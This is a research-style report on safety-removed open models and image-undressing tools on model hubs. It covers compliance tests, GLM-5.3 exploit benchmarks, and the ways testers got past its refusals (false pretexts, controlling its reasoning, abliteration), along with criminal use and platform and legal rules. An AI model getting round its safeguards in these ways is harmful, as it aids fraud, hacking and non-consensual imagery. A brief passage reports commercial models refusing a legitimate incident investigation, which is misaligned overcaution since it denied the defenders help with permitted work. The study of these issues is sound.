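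Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*, contrasts these results with Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT, which refuse such requests. However, Ding and colleagues cite a *WIRED* investigation that found people had used both systems to edit photographs of clothed women to show them in bikinis.

Bouchaud and Semenzin set up their own image-editing Spaces to see what people ask for, with nothing in the branding to suggest sexual use. The Spaces recorded each request and returned an error message instead of a picture. In a week, they received 1,081 different submissions in 33 languages. Google's language model Gemma 4 sorted the submissions, and the researchers checked some of its answers by hand.

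By this classification, about 790 of the requests (73%) were sexual. Of these, 83% were for undressing or otherwise sexualising the person in the uploaded picture, and 95% of those people were women. About 53 of the sexual requests (6.7%) targeted a minor. Gemma 4 classified only 3.6% of requests as involving a recognisable person. The others appeared to involve ordinary people, although some of the pictures may have been AI-generated.

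Bouchaud and Semenzin call 73% a lower bound on the share of explicit requests at such Spaces, because they had not advertised theirs for sexual use. But the experiment could also have inflated the share. Users who received an error may have reworded their request and tried again, and the researchers could not link repeated attempts because they protected privacy by not recording accounts. People whose requests mainstream services refuse also have to look elsewhere, unlike people who want to remove a background. The 73% describes requests to a few unfamiliar apps in one week, and the share of users behind them is unknown. Even if a moderate number of requests were misclassified, most would still be sexual. The figure for minors is less certain, because it rests on few cases and on a model's estimates of age.

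Within days of the audit, France's High Commissioner for Children referred the findings to the European Commission, the French reporting service for illegal online content and the country's media regulator, according to *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (Loupia, 2026).

Public adapters and hosted editors seem to threaten different people. An adapter attracts users if many strangers want pictures of the same person, so the public collections largely depict actors, musicians and influencers. An editor works on any photograph, including one of a neighbour. A ban on celebrity adapters would do little to protect most of the people in the pictures that users sent to the test Spaces.

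### What descriptions and training records reveal

Qiu, Fang and colleagues (2026) note in *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models* that hubs still rely heavily on uploaders' descriptions, tags, trigger words and sample images to moderate adapters. Africa and colleagues found that this information is uneven when they surveyed the model cards and embedded training records of 63,288 image adapters from one large hub, which they do not name.

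The detail in a training record depends mostly on the software the uploader used. One popular program, used for 21% of the adapters in the sample, writes the training settings into the file, along with information about the images and how often each caption and trigger word occurred. A second program, used for 45%, records little more than the base model, the length of training and one trigger word. The rest of the adapters were made with a mix of other programs, and their records vary in detail. Two similar adapters can therefore look very different to a moderator even if neither uploader meant to hide anything.

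Technical facts are much easier to obtain. Africa and colleagues identified the base-model family for 98% of the adapters, and 69% belonged to the Flux family. They read the rank of 92% from the weight files. A moderator can learn from this information which model an adapter fits, but not whom or what it depicts. Unusual trigger words appear in 12% of the detailed records, but they do not prove that an adapter has a backdoor.

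Wagner and Cetinic examined the 40,000 most downloaded Civitai models and found that about half of those with readable training captions had at least one sexual tag. In 5.6%, the captions included terms that usually refer to sexualised depictions of minors. Automatic tagging programs write many training captions, often using the vocabulary of an anime site where sexual terms are common, so a tag may be wrong or may describe a drawing. A tag would be a reason to examine a model more closely, but it doesn't establish what the training images showed.

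An uploader who wants to mislead moderators controls an adapter's title, description and sample images, and can alter its training record. Africa and colleagues therefore tried to identify an adapter's subject from its weights.

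## Tests of safety-removed language models and evidence of criminal use

Researchers can test a safety-removed language model by sending it harmful requests and counting how many it answers. In a 2025 test, 20 altered models from Hugging Face answered 80% of such requests on average, compared with 19% for five unaltered ones. These figures measure how often the models answer, but the usefulness of the answers to a criminal depends mainly on the base model. There is much less evidence about the use of these models in actual crimes than about their answers to test requests.

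### Twenty models and 50 requests

The 80% figure comes from *Uncensored AI in the Wild*. Running the models in all 8,608 repositories would have taken too much computing power, so Sokhansanj used a script to choose 20. The script kept models that looked modified and could run on local hardware. Within each family of base models, it ranked them by size, with preference for releases from the previous six months, and took the top one. The selection covers the main families and includes both compressed and uncompressed models, but it favours large, recent ones. The most common size in the full collection is about 8 billion weights.

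The language model DeepSeek R1 drafted the requests, and Sokhansanj reviewed and edited them by hand into a final set of 50. They cover harmful instructions, bias, misinformation and breaches of regulations, including some rules specific to the EU or China. Only three attempt a "jailbreak", a prompt written to get around a model's refusals, because a model without refusals should answer a plain request. Sokhansanj also avoided well-known sets of test questions, since people who remove refusals may have trained their models on them.

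GPT-5 graded the answers, and both partial and full compliance counted towards the 80%. On a sample of 300 answers, GPT-5 agreed with Sokhansanj on whether the model had complied 99.7% of the time. Meta's Llama 3.3 agreed only 68.3% of the time, so the choice of grader can change the result considerably. Only Sokhansanj labelled the sample, so the check shows that GPT-5 applied one person's standard consistently, but other people might judge compliance differently.

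10a Labs cites a lower compliance rate from this study, 74.1%, which comes from the September 2025 preprint of *Uncensored AI in the Wild*. The preprint gives 18.8% for the unaltered models. The journal version, published a month later, reports 80.0% for the modified models and 19.2% for the unaltered ones. A change of grader may explain the difference, because the journal version's comparison of graders includes a Claude model released after the preprint. The journal figures supersede the earlier ones and are supported by the check against human labels.

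### Which requests the altered models answered

The gap between altered and unaltered models was widest for requests for harmful instructions, such as help with phishing or fraud. In Sokhansanj's test, unaltered models answered practically none of these requests, while altered models answered more than 75%. The increase was smallest for requests for biased content, perhaps because people who remove refusals pay less attention to such requests.

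The 80% average is a poor measure of danger, because some of the 50 requests are unsafe only under particular laws. For example, unaltered models already answered many of the requests that conflict with Chinese rules on deepfakes and social stability. The baseline also comes from only five unaltered models. One of them, a DeepSeek release, complied with 39% of the requests, and the other four averaged about 14%.

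Sokhansanj found no systematic relationship between a model's size and its compliance. A model with about 14 billion weights ranked sixth, ahead of many larger ones, and one compressed to 5 bits per weight ranked second. Sokhansanj argues that the method and the training data matter more than scale. The test of this is weak because the twenty models came from different families and were altered in different ways. With 50 requests per model, chance alone would often move a score of 80% by five or six points. A better experiment would apply one method to several sizes of the same base model. Still, the result makes it likely that a small model on a home computer can comply as often as a large one on a server.

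The most compliant model that Sokhansanj tested was a merge, and it refused less often than one of its parent models, which was also tested. The merge that Lin and colleagues tested had a refusal rate between those of its two parents. A hub therefore can't predict a merged model's behaviour by averaging its parents' scores. Models that combined abliteration with further fine-tuning also ranked near the top for compliance.

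*Uncensored AI in the Wild* reports in its main text that the five most downloaded accounts supply 60.6% of downloads. Its abstract gives a similar share for the top 5% of providers, but that would be 65 accounts, and just 20 accounts supply 86%.

### Willingness and ability

A model gives useful help with a crime only if it attempts the task and the attempt succeeds. If w is the chance that it attempts the task and a is the chance that an attempt works, then:

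chance of useful help = w × a

Removing refusals raises the compliance rate, w, but adds little or no knowledge, so the success rate, a, stays roughly the same. In Sokhansanj's test, the average compliance rate was 0.19 for unaltered models and 0.80 for altered ones. At those rates, if a base model succeeds at some harmful task in 1% of its attempts, the unaltered model would give useful help with about 2 in 1,000 requests and the altered one with 8. If a better base model succeeds in 12% of its attempts, its altered version would help with 96 in 1,000. Once w is close to 1, only a more capable base model can increase the danger much further.

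How much a model's refusals and skill matter depends on the crime. Almost any current language model can write a convincing phishing email, so refusal is the main obstacle, and removing it from a small model may be enough. Breaking into a modern web browser requires skill that few models have, so a weak model will fail even without refusals.

A safety-removed model can also contribute to an attack that it could not carry out alone, because criminals can use it for requests that a more capable model might refuse, then use the more capable model to improve the result. Sokhansanj cites a team that produced basic ransomware, software that locks a victim's files for money, with an uncensored model and then improved the ransomware with a more capable model that still had its safeguards.

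Open models, which anyone can alter, are quickly becoming more capable. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) compared them with closed models, which users can reach only through the developer's service. It found that two open Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the hacking ability of leading closed models from four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reached a similar result in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which rates the model's hacking ability as similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model released four months earlier.

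### GLM-5.3 and browser exploits

The Chinese company Zhipu AI, known abroad as Z.ai, launched GLM-5.3 in August 2026 and published its weights about two weeks later. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues tested it for Anthropic, the US developer of the Claude models (*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, 2026). *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) gives the detailed results.

In one test, GLM-5.3 tried to build complete exploits (programs that use a flaw to attack a system) for known flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs websites' code. It succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts (12%). Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given only to selected defenders because of its hacking ability, succeeded in 56. On 100 tasks that required taking full control of open-source programs, GLM-5.3 scored 4% and Mythos Preview 6%, while GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored zero.

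A few successes in 100 tasks don't establish an exact rate, but a session with a human researcher also suggests that the model has this ability. The researcher had GLM-5.3 work on a popular browser for a day and spent less than an hour attending to it. According to Vonk, the model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. Anthropic reported the flaws to the browser's maintainers.

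CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September, twelve days before Anthropic's. It called GLM-5.3 "the most cyber-capable open-weight model released to date", but put it about four months behind the best US models on a combined measure. CAISI's scores look very different from Anthropic's, even on the same benchmark.

| Benchmark | Tester | How the tester scored it | GLM-5.3 | Comparison |
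|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Anthropic | Complete exploits per attempt | 12% | 14% (Mythos Preview) |
| ExploitBench | CAISI | Best of three attempts, with partial credit | 61.1% | 100% (best US score) |
| Binary Exploitation | Anthropic | Full control of the program | 4% | 6% (Mythos Preview) |
| ExploitGym | CAISI | Best of three attempts, with partial credit | 9.4% | 44.4% (best US score) |

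Vonk attributes the differences to the scoring. Partial credit seems to matter more than the extra attempts. With a 12% chance per attempt, three attempts would produce a complete exploit on at most about 32% of tasks (1 − 0.88³), well short of 61.1%. If the two testers used similar tasks and settings, partial credit probably explains most of the remaining gap. Anthropic's 12% is more relevant to a criminal who needs a working exploit, while CAISI's score is a better measure of how far the model gets before it fails.

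Both testers switched off the US models' safeguards, so these scores reflect the models' abilities rather than what the public can obtain. The public can download and alter GLM-5.3 but not Mythos Preview.

The security company Irregular ran longer simulations that required a model to complete several stages of an attack. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 scenarios at least once, Irregular's best result for an openly available model. This doesn't show that the model can complete those scenarios reliably, but an attacker who can keep trying may need only one success.

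### GLM-5.3 with its refusals removed

Fasano and colleagues separately tested the model's willingness to comply in simulated scenarios where it was supposed to refuse. They tried three ways around its safeguards, with 50 runs each. The model complied in 64% of runs when given a false account of the task's purpose, in 92% when the team controlled the start of its reasoning, and in 100% after they removed its refusals by abliteration.

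The 100% figure applies only to those simulated scenarios. According to Vonk, the altered model still refused 2% to 12% of a separate set of clearly harmful requests, down from more than 90% before the change. The 12% success rate on browser exploits comes from other tasks, so it can't be combined with the 100% figure to estimate the altered model's chance of carrying out an attack.

Abliteration made less difference in the simulated scenarios than in Sokhansanj's test, where the rates were 19% and 80%. The false account alone had worked about two thirds of the time, and the gap between 92% and 100% is only four runs, which could be chance. When a base model's safeguards are weak, a safety-removed copy mainly saves the user from having to deceive the model each time.

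NIST (2026), the US standards institute that houses CAISI, found that GLM-5.2 seemed to resist jailbreaks better than other open Chinese models. But it warned that users who run an open model themselves can get round its safeguards, however well it resists jailbreaks.

Fasano and colleagues contrast GLM-5.3 with safeguarded Claude models, against which the same attacks did not succeed. They could try only the false account on Claude, because Anthropic's service does not let customers control the start of the model's reasoning or edit its weights. The comparison therefore supports the claim that restricted access prevents some attacks, but it is weaker evidence of how well Claude's training would hold up if its weights were public. Vonk also notes that Anthropic has a commercial interest in this conclusion, since it keeps its weights private and competes with a cheaper open model. CAISI has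 independently assessed GLM-5.3's ability, but Anthropic's refusal results still rest on its own tests.

### How much ability the models lose

Editing or retraining a model to remove refusals could also damage its other abilities, but the damage researchers have measured is small. In Sokhansanj's test, 0.6% of the altered models' answers were errors and 2.6% were nonsense, while the unaltered models produced neither. Sokhansanj concludes that people can remove safeguards without losing capability. The data do not support so strong a conclusion, because a fluent answer can still be wrong and the test did not check whether instructions would work.

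The GLM-5.3 study gives better evidence. Vonk reports that the altered model did no worse on science questions than the original, which makes a broad loss of knowledge unlikely. But attacking a system takes much longer than answering a question, and a small increase in errors could add up over hundreds of steps. To measure that effect, researchers would have to run the same exploit tasks on the model before and after safety removal.

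### Evidence from criminal services

Lin and colleagues provide the most direct evidence of criminal use. Earlier research had found that criminals sell services that run on uncensored models. Many such models carry no clear label, but Lin and colleagues found some of them through their graph of parent models and training datasets.

They report hundreds of malicious applications that use these models. The services include erotic role-play, sexual material involving children and malicious code. They also found criminals on underground forums sharing techniques and scripts for building cheap alternatives to the malicious chatbots that others sell. At least some criminals therefore know about uncensored models and want to use them.

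The count of applications is harder to interpret because its "malicious" total combines erotic role-play between adult characters, which is lawful in many places, with sexual material involving children, which is a serious crime. Reviewers who read a GitHub sample by hand found no hacking or fraud tools among the malicious applications. A service that advertises malicious code may have few customers or sell code that does not work. Similarly, the malicious purpose of the GitHub applications that 10a Labs counted does not establish that they had victims.

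Reports from real attacks suggest that models' limited ability still constrained criminal use in mid-2026. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) cites analysts who warned that attackers could run GLM-5.2 on their own machines for phishing and fraud. But most AI-written malware found in real attacks was still poor. This would be expected if writing a deceptive message takes much less ability than writing effective malware.

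GLM-5.3 is more capable but has a short track record. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, cites AI researcher Nathan Lambert's observation on 6 October 2026 that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model more than a month after its weights were released. Lambert argues that this weakens the case for banning open models. The lack of attributed attacks is some evidence against an immediate wave of major attacks, but planning and investigating an attack can take longer than a month. Running a model on one's own machine also leaves no records with a provider, so investigators may find an attack without learning which model helped.

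### Whether hub distribution makes crimes possible

A criminal who used a safety-removed model might have been able to commit the same crime without a hub, by removing the refusals privately, deceiving an unaltered model or working without AI. To show that the crime depended on the hub, an investigator would have to identify the model, trace the file to an upload and establish what the criminal could have done without that upload.

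A seized computer or server could settle the first two points, because an exact copy of a file can be matched to the version on the hub. Download records will often be less useful. Sokhansanj notes that a model's original developer may require a login, but third parties who repost the model need not, so people can download it without identifying themselves.

It is harder to establish what alternatives the offender had. Messages or search histories might show that someone had failed to get help from ordinary models, lacked the skill to alter one and succeeded only after downloading a ready-made version. Researchers could also look for changes across many offenders. If a hub removed a widely used altered model and its copies but left the base model available, a lasting fall in crimes that depended on the altered model would suggest that its distribution had contributed to them. Researchers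 would need to compare these crimes with similar ones that did not depend on the model, and check that offenders had not obtained the same file elsewhere.

Hubs probably benefit individuals more than organised criminal groups, judging by the cost of removing a model's refusals privately. Vonk reports that Anthropic's team used about 2,200 hours of graphics-processor time, worth roughly $4,400, to remove GLM-5.3's refusals. Anthropic estimates that an experienced team would need about $1,200. This is a small obstacle for an organised criminal group, which would need data-centre hardware to run the model anyway. For one person renting such hardware for a few hours, a free altered copy could remove most of the cost and nearly all of the technical work. Altered versions of GLM-5.3 were online within days of its release.

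Smaller models are much cheaper to alter. Sokhansanj cites an experiment in which researchers needed 100 examples and about an hour on a consumer graphics card to make a Llama 2 model answer nearly every request it had previously refused. Free software has since made it easier to remove a model's refusals. People who can't use that software have few hosted alternatives, since Sokhansanj found only one uncensored model among 529 on OpenRouter, a large service that sells access to many developers' models. Hubs therefore probably matter most to individuals with little skill who want a small model for fraud, harassment or similar crimes, and least to well-funded hacking groups.

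None of these studies shows that a crime depended on a hub. Lin and colleagues come closest, because they connect models on a hub to services that criminals offer. But they do not trace any offender from a download to a victim, and the scripts on underground forums suggest that some of these criminals could build what they need themselves.

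## Platform rules, legal duties and the dispute over hosting

Hugging Face's content policy bans models designed to produce malicious code, but it does not make clear whether a general language model may stay on the hub after someone has removed its refusals. The law is much clearer about image tools than about text models. Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned AI systems that make non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) or child sexual abuse material (CSAM). It is less clear how far the ban applies to an adapter file, which does nothing on its own.

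### Both content and an open-ended tool

Scholars of platform governance describe models as both content and open-ended tools, and consider them among the hardest material for a platform to moderate, because what a model produces depends on what its users ask for and often on what else they combine it with. A hub that treats a model only as content, like a photograph, will search the file for unlawful material and usually find only numbers. If it treats the model only as a tool, it has to predict what thousands of strangers will do with it, and almost any capable model could help a few of them do harm.

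Hubs have responded with licences, access restrictions, automated checks and policies developed in public, all of which have limits. In its *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3*, Hugging Face promotes Open Responsible AI Licenses, which allow any use of a model except for listed harmful purposes. A developer can take legal action against someone who breaks such a licence, but only after learning of the breach, and a model run on a home computer sends the developer no record of its use.

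Hugging Face explained the reasons for its rules in *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023). The company made consent a core value because the law on people's rights over their work, image and privacy was still developing. It also preferred to let users and uploaders settle conflicts themselves, "intervening only when necessary".

Consent is a useful test for an adapter that depicts a real person, because that person either agreed to it or did not. It is much less useful for a language model without refusals, because the person running the model wants it to comply, and any future victim of fraud or hacking is unknown when the file goes online.

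### What Hugging Face bans and what it leaves open

ConductAtlas, an independent service that archives platforms' terms, last captured the Hugging Face policy on 21 October 2026. The policy was dated 10 April 2025, and ConductAtlas had recorded no change since its first capture.

The clauses on harm to people appear in ConductAtlas' *Restricted Content Categories Including Minor Safety and Privacy*. They ban sexual content "used for harassment, bullying, or created without explicit consent", and any sexual content involving minors. They also cover terrorist content and violations of a third party's privacy. The clauses clearly ban an adapter whose file name advertises pornography of a named actress. It is less clear whether they ban an adapter trained on the same actress's red-carpet photographs, since the file is not sexual content and may never produce any without a second adapter.

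The clause most relevant to language models is in ConductAtlas' *Platform Abuse and Security Violations*. It bans content designed to damage systems or gain unauthorised access to them, and "content that attempts to transmit or generate malicious code". A model fine-tuned on malware and advertised for writing malware would break this rule.

The clause probably does not cover a general model without refusals. Such a model will probably write malicious code if a user asks, but so will many unaltered models if the user gives a false reason. If the ability to write such code were enough to break the rule, Hugging Face would have to remove most capable programming models. The words "designed" and "attempts" suggest that the purpose of the upload matters, and a model made to answer every kind of question has no single purpose. This narrower reading also fits the hub's practice, since thousands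 of openly labelled safety-removed models have stayed online. But leaving them online is not the same as permitting them in writing, and the company could read the clause more strictly later.

Under the text in ConductAtlas' *Discretionary ML-Related Content Moderation*, Hugging Face may also act against material outside its listed categories when progress in AI creates new problems. ConductAtlas notes that this clause sets no criteria, procedure or notice period. The company can therefore respond to a new kind of harmful model without first rewriting its rules, but uploaders can't tell in advance whether their model is acceptable.

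The policy also requires uploaders, before they post anything, to take "appropriate steps to minimise the risk" that their content could be used to generate child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material. This may be the policy's strongest basis for taking down a safety-removed model, because removing refusals makes a model more likely to write terrorist propaganda on request. An uploader could argue that a warning or an access restriction is an appropriate step, and the clause contains no test for deciding whether it is.

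It is also unclear whether the duty binds all users or only Australian users. The quoted sentence covers anyone who uploads, and ConductAtlas' summary applies it to all users, but the same page labels the provision a rule for Australian users. The narrower scope is plausible because the wording closely follows Australian online safety law.

Clear violations of Hugging Face's rules are "subject to immediate action", according to ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*. The company can remove or disable the content and suspend or close the account. An uploader who disagrees can complain to the company or go to a certified out-of-court dispute body.

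### Reports, gates and warning labels

Anyone who finds a harmful model on Hugging Face can report it from the model's page. According to the site's *Moderation* guide, the reporter chooses a reason, such as an ethical or legal issue, and writes a description. The site then opens a public discussion. Reports about comments go to the moderation team instead.

Public reports let the uploader reply and let other users see that someone has raised a problem. But they expose the reporter to the uploader and the uploader's supporters. A woman who finds an adapter of herself would have to draw attention to it to complain this way. She could instead contact the company directly, if she knows she can.

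Gated access lets an uploader make people log in, share contact details and accept conditions before they download a model. The uploader can approve requests automatically or one at a time. A research group could use this to share a safety-removed model with other researchers and keep a record of who has it. However, the uploader decides whether to use a gate, and anyone who gets access can repost the files without one. Two thirds of the repositories that 10a Labs counted were repackaged copies, so a gate on the original would often do little to restrict access.

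Uploaders can also add a "Not For All Audiences" tag, which puts a warning in front of the model's description. Visitors must click through the warning to read the page, according to ConductAtlas. The tag helps people avoid sexual or violent material, but it does not prevent anyone from downloading the model, and an uploader who wants to avoid scrutiny can leave it off.

### Why a malware scan does not test behaviour

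Hugging Face also scans uploads for malicious code. The security company Protect AI carries out scans, and users can see the results before they download a model, according to the *Hugging Face* guide from Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner.

These scans matter because many older model files use Pickle, a Python format that can run instructions while a program loads the file. An attacker can hide a command among the weights and take over the computer of anyone who opens the model. *Some Models Pose Security Risk* reports that about 20% of the flagged models it describes opened a "reverse shell", a connection through which an outsider could control the machine. About 95% of the flagged models used PyTorch, a common software library for AI. Many seemed to come from a South Korean research network, so security researchers may have made some of them as tests.

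This type of malware scanner looks for executable code. Removing a model's refusals replaces some of the numbers in its weight matrices with other valid numbers and adds no code. Newer formats such as safetensors store only numbers and a description of their layout, so a safety-removed model in that format can pass the scan.

The scan result can therefore mislead people about how a model behaves, whether the file passes or fails. A green mark beside a file means that the scanner found no known threat to the computer that loads it. A model that writes ransomware on request may have a clean file, because it generates the ransomware only when asked, while a model that still refuses harmful requests may carry a virus. Learning how a model behaves requires running it or analysing its weights for that purpose.

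### Rules on other hubs

GitHub, which mostly hosts code, has a more specific rule for AI tools. Its policy *Synthetic Media and AI Tools* bans projects designed for, encouraging or supporting the creation of CSAM, NCII or terrorist propaganda. Moderators consider how the maker configured and marketed the project, what its documentation and links contain, and what help its maintainers give users. This approach can catch a neutral-looking tool whose maker explains elsewhere how to use it to make fake nude images of a classmate, but it is slow because someone has to read all of that material for each project.

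Civitai went further in May 2025 and banned all models of real people, including those with no sexual content. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* attributes the ban to pressure from payment processors. Under a complete ban, moderators don't have to guess how people will use a portrait adapter, but people also can't share models of themselves.

| Hub | Sexual content depicting real people | Language models without refusals |
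|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Banned without explicit consent | Policy leaves the question open |
| GitHub | Bans projects that are designed for it or support it | AI-tools rule bans certain purposes, not missing refusals |
| Civitai | Bans all models of real people | Site focuses on images and video |
| Ollama | Registry consists mainly of language models | Registry includes them |
| ModelScope | Chinese law applies | Chinese government regulates access |

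The Ollama entry describes what Ollama's registry contains, which is weaker evidence than a written rule. Sokhansanj attributes ModelScope's tighter control to the Chinese state, so the hub's own preferences may matter little.

### The EU ban on nudification tools

The EU amended its AI Act, the main European law on artificial intelligence, in July 2026. The amendment, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), prohibits placing on the market, putting into service or using an AI system that generates realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. A parallel clause covers child sexual abuse material (CSAM). The amendment entered into force on 27 July, and both bans have applied since 2 December.

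A provider breaks the law if its system is intended to produce the prohibited material. It also breaks the law if the system lacks adequate safeguards and the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that requires no significant technical modification.

An app that offers to undress people meets the first condition. The second condition could apply to many general image editors on Hugging Face. Most of the leading editing models that Bouchaud and Semenzin tested undressed a person on request, so the outcome is easy to foresee and reproduce. The provider of an app built on such a model would then need safeguards that satisfy the law.

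According to *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, Recital 12's examples of safeguards include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering requests and outputs, and acting on reports of abuse. Recitals are not binding, but courts and authorities use them to interpret the law. The safeguards must match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. If users get around them, the provider must take reasonable corrective measures, which depend partly on how it released the system. A company that runs an editor on its own servers can block a new workaround for everyone, but the developer of a downloaded model can't change copies people already have.

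Whether sharing an adapter is illegal is less clear. Alexandersson (2026), in *EU reglerar nu vad AI får skapa*, first writes that distributing bare weights is not obviously covered, but then that uploading a LoRA adapter made to undress people in images is illegal. Köver (2026), in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*, explains that anyone who strips the safeguards from an open model creates a new system and is liable for it. This protects the original developer, but it does not establish that an adapter alone counts as a system.

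The ban may not cover a lone adapter file, because it applies to AI systems. Recital 97 of the original 2024 act distinguishes systems from models, which need further components, such as a user interface, to become systems. An adapter is even less complete than a model. A hosted app with an adapter inside it is clearly a system, and a download that bundles a model with a ready-to-use program probably is too. A regulator could still argue that the maker of a lone adapter supplied the decisive part of a prohibited system.

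It is also unclear whether loading a ready-made adapter counts as a "significant technical modification" of the base model, since it may take only a few clicks, although training an adapter takes some skill. If regulators decide that it does not count, the provider of an image program that accepts adapters might have to guard against the well-known harmful ones. The European Commission has published draft guidelines on the bans and is taking comments until 8 January 2027.

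The EU amendment probably doesn't cover a person who generates such images at home, although Alexandersson writes that doing so directly breaks it. The amendment bans use by a "deployer", which the AI Act defines to exclude personal, non-professional activity. National criminal law is more likely to apply to a private person, as Alexandersson also notes. A separate EU directive from 2024 requires member states to criminalise making sexual deepfakes and then sharing them publicly without consent, with a deadline of June 2027 for putting it into national law.

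### What European law requires of a hub

A hub that hosts another person's upload is not necessarily the provider of the system. Its duties come mainly from the Digital Services Act, which has applied to hosting services in the EU since February 2024, wherever the company is based. Under the act, a host is not liable for illegal content it does not know about, but once it has actual knowledge, it must act quickly or lose this protection. It must offer a way to report illegal content and give uploaders reasons when it removes their files. Governments may not order it to monitor everything it stores. *What does the EU ban on nonconsensual sexual AI content cover?* (Yokota, 2026) discusses these rules on reporting and remedies together with the new ban.

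Enforcement therefore depends largely on notices. If a regulator sends Hugging Face a precise notice about an app made for undressing people, the company has good reason to remove it promptly. But an upload that no one has noticed will not prompt a notice. If the ban does not cover bare adapters, a notice about one would have to rely on some other law, such as a national offence or the depicted person's data protection rights.

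It is easier to argue that Hugging Face does more than store files when it runs an app on its own servers, because it could then inspect each request. But a court would not have to accept that argument just because the company controls the hardware.

According to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*, national authorities and the Commission's AI Office share enforcement of the ban, and individuals can complain to them or go to court. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. The 7% figure is larger once turnover exceeds €500 million.

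On the first day, the Commission also used the Digital Services Act to request information from Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta about nudification apps on their services. This choice makes sense if most users find the apps through app stores and search engines, but the Commission sent no request to Hugging Face, where app makers can obtain the underlying models.

The ban had little visible effect at first. *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (NewsIreland.EU, 2026) reported on 3 December, a day after the ban took effect, that nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU. That was too soon to judge enforcement, though the site operators had known the date for months.

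### The United States, Britain and Australia

The US Take It Down Act, in force since May 2025, makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of a person without consent, including realistic computer-generated ones. Since 19 May 2026, platforms that mainly host user-generated content must also remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request from the person depicted. If a model hub counts as such a platform, it must delete a sexual sample picture from an adapter's page on such a request, but the person has no similar right to have the adapter removed because the act covers only depictions. ComplexDiscovery's *Three Jurisdictions, Two Weeks* draws the same contrast, describing US and British regulators as focusing on posted content and the EU as acting earlier in the supply chain.

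The Crime and Policing Bill, which the UK government introduced in February 2025, set out an offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying an image generator designed to produce CSAM. This wording suits adapters better than the EU's because it does not depend on whether a file is a complete system. The offence has no legal force until Parliament passes the bill and the relevant section takes effect. The Online Safety Act already requires services within its scope to assess and reduce the risk of illegal content, including CSAM images that users post.

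Australia has the most direct rule for hubs. An industry standard that took effect in December 2024 regulates model distribution platforms, among other services. It covers the most serious prohibited material, including child sexual exploitation material and pro-terror material, the two categories covered by the duty Hugging Face places on uploaders. Regulators can therefore ask what a hub does about the models themselves, even if no one has posted an illegal image.

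None of these laws bans a general language model merely because it does not refuse requests. The EU's new clauses concern images, video, audio and similar material, so a model that only writes text appears to fall outside them. The AI Act also places duties on developers of general-purpose models. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, these duties normally apply to someone who modifies a model only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Removing refusals uses a tiny fraction of that. A person who uses a safety-removed model for fraud still commits fraud, and an uploader who knowingly helps a particular criminal may be an accomplice. These offences depend on what people do and know, which a hub usually can't infer from the model file.

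### Nvidia's agreement to buy Hugging Face

Hugging Face, the largest hub, may soon change owners. On 3 September 2026, Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, agreed to buy it for $12.93 billion, though ownership passes only when the sale closes. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Huang (2026) promised that the hub would remain open to models from every developer and would not require Nvidia hardware.

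A sale to Nvidia would not by itself change the content policy, but it could expose the hub to larger fines. EU competition authorities often count a parent company's turnover when they calculate fines. If AI regulators did the same, a fine of 7% of turnover would be based on Nvidia's turnover, which is far larger than Hugging Face's. The hub might then remove doubtful uploads more readily. But Nvidia also sells the chips on which people run open models, so it has a commercial reason to keep the collection large.

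### The case for hosting

Supporters of open hubs point to the benefits of published weights. Huang argues that open models let universities, start-ups and public institutions build on advanced systems without training their own, and keep AI leadership from concentrating in a few companies. In *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026), the civil society group AlgorithmWatch argues that providers who take appropriate precautions should not be liable when other people misuse their systems. Köver reports that the group fears excessive liability would paralyse free research and leave the market to the large corporations that already dominate it.

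These arguments are strong for ordinary open models but weaker for safety-removed ones, because the person who removes the safeguards undoes a precaution the developer took. AlgorithmWatch's position would protect the developer but not necessarily the modifier.

The case for hosting safety-removed models in particular rests partly on user control. Refusals reflect the judgement of the company that trained the model, and sometimes the demands of its government. A novelist may want a violent scene, and a historian may want a Chinese model to discuss events that the Chinese authorities censor. Someone who runs a model on their own computer can reasonably object to a company blocking lawful work. This argument is stronger for removing particular refusals than for removing all of them, since neither the novelist nor the historian needs help with a phishing campaign. But the common methods remove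 refusals broadly, and a user may have no practical way to remove only the unwanted ones.

Researchers also need altered models. They can compare a model before and after safety removal to learn how refusals work, measure what an attacker could obtain, or test a detector. Shared copies let several teams study the same weights, which makes their results easier to check. A gated repository would serve most of this work nearly as well as an open one, though it would add some delay and paperwork.

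The best-known example cited by defenders of hosting comes from security work. In July 2026, commercial models refused to help Hugging Face analyse logs from an attack, so the company used an open model instead. Attack logs contain the intruder's commands, so a safeguard that reacts to malicious code can easily misclassify the victim's investigation as an attack. An organisation has little time during an incident to persuade a provider that its request is legitimate.

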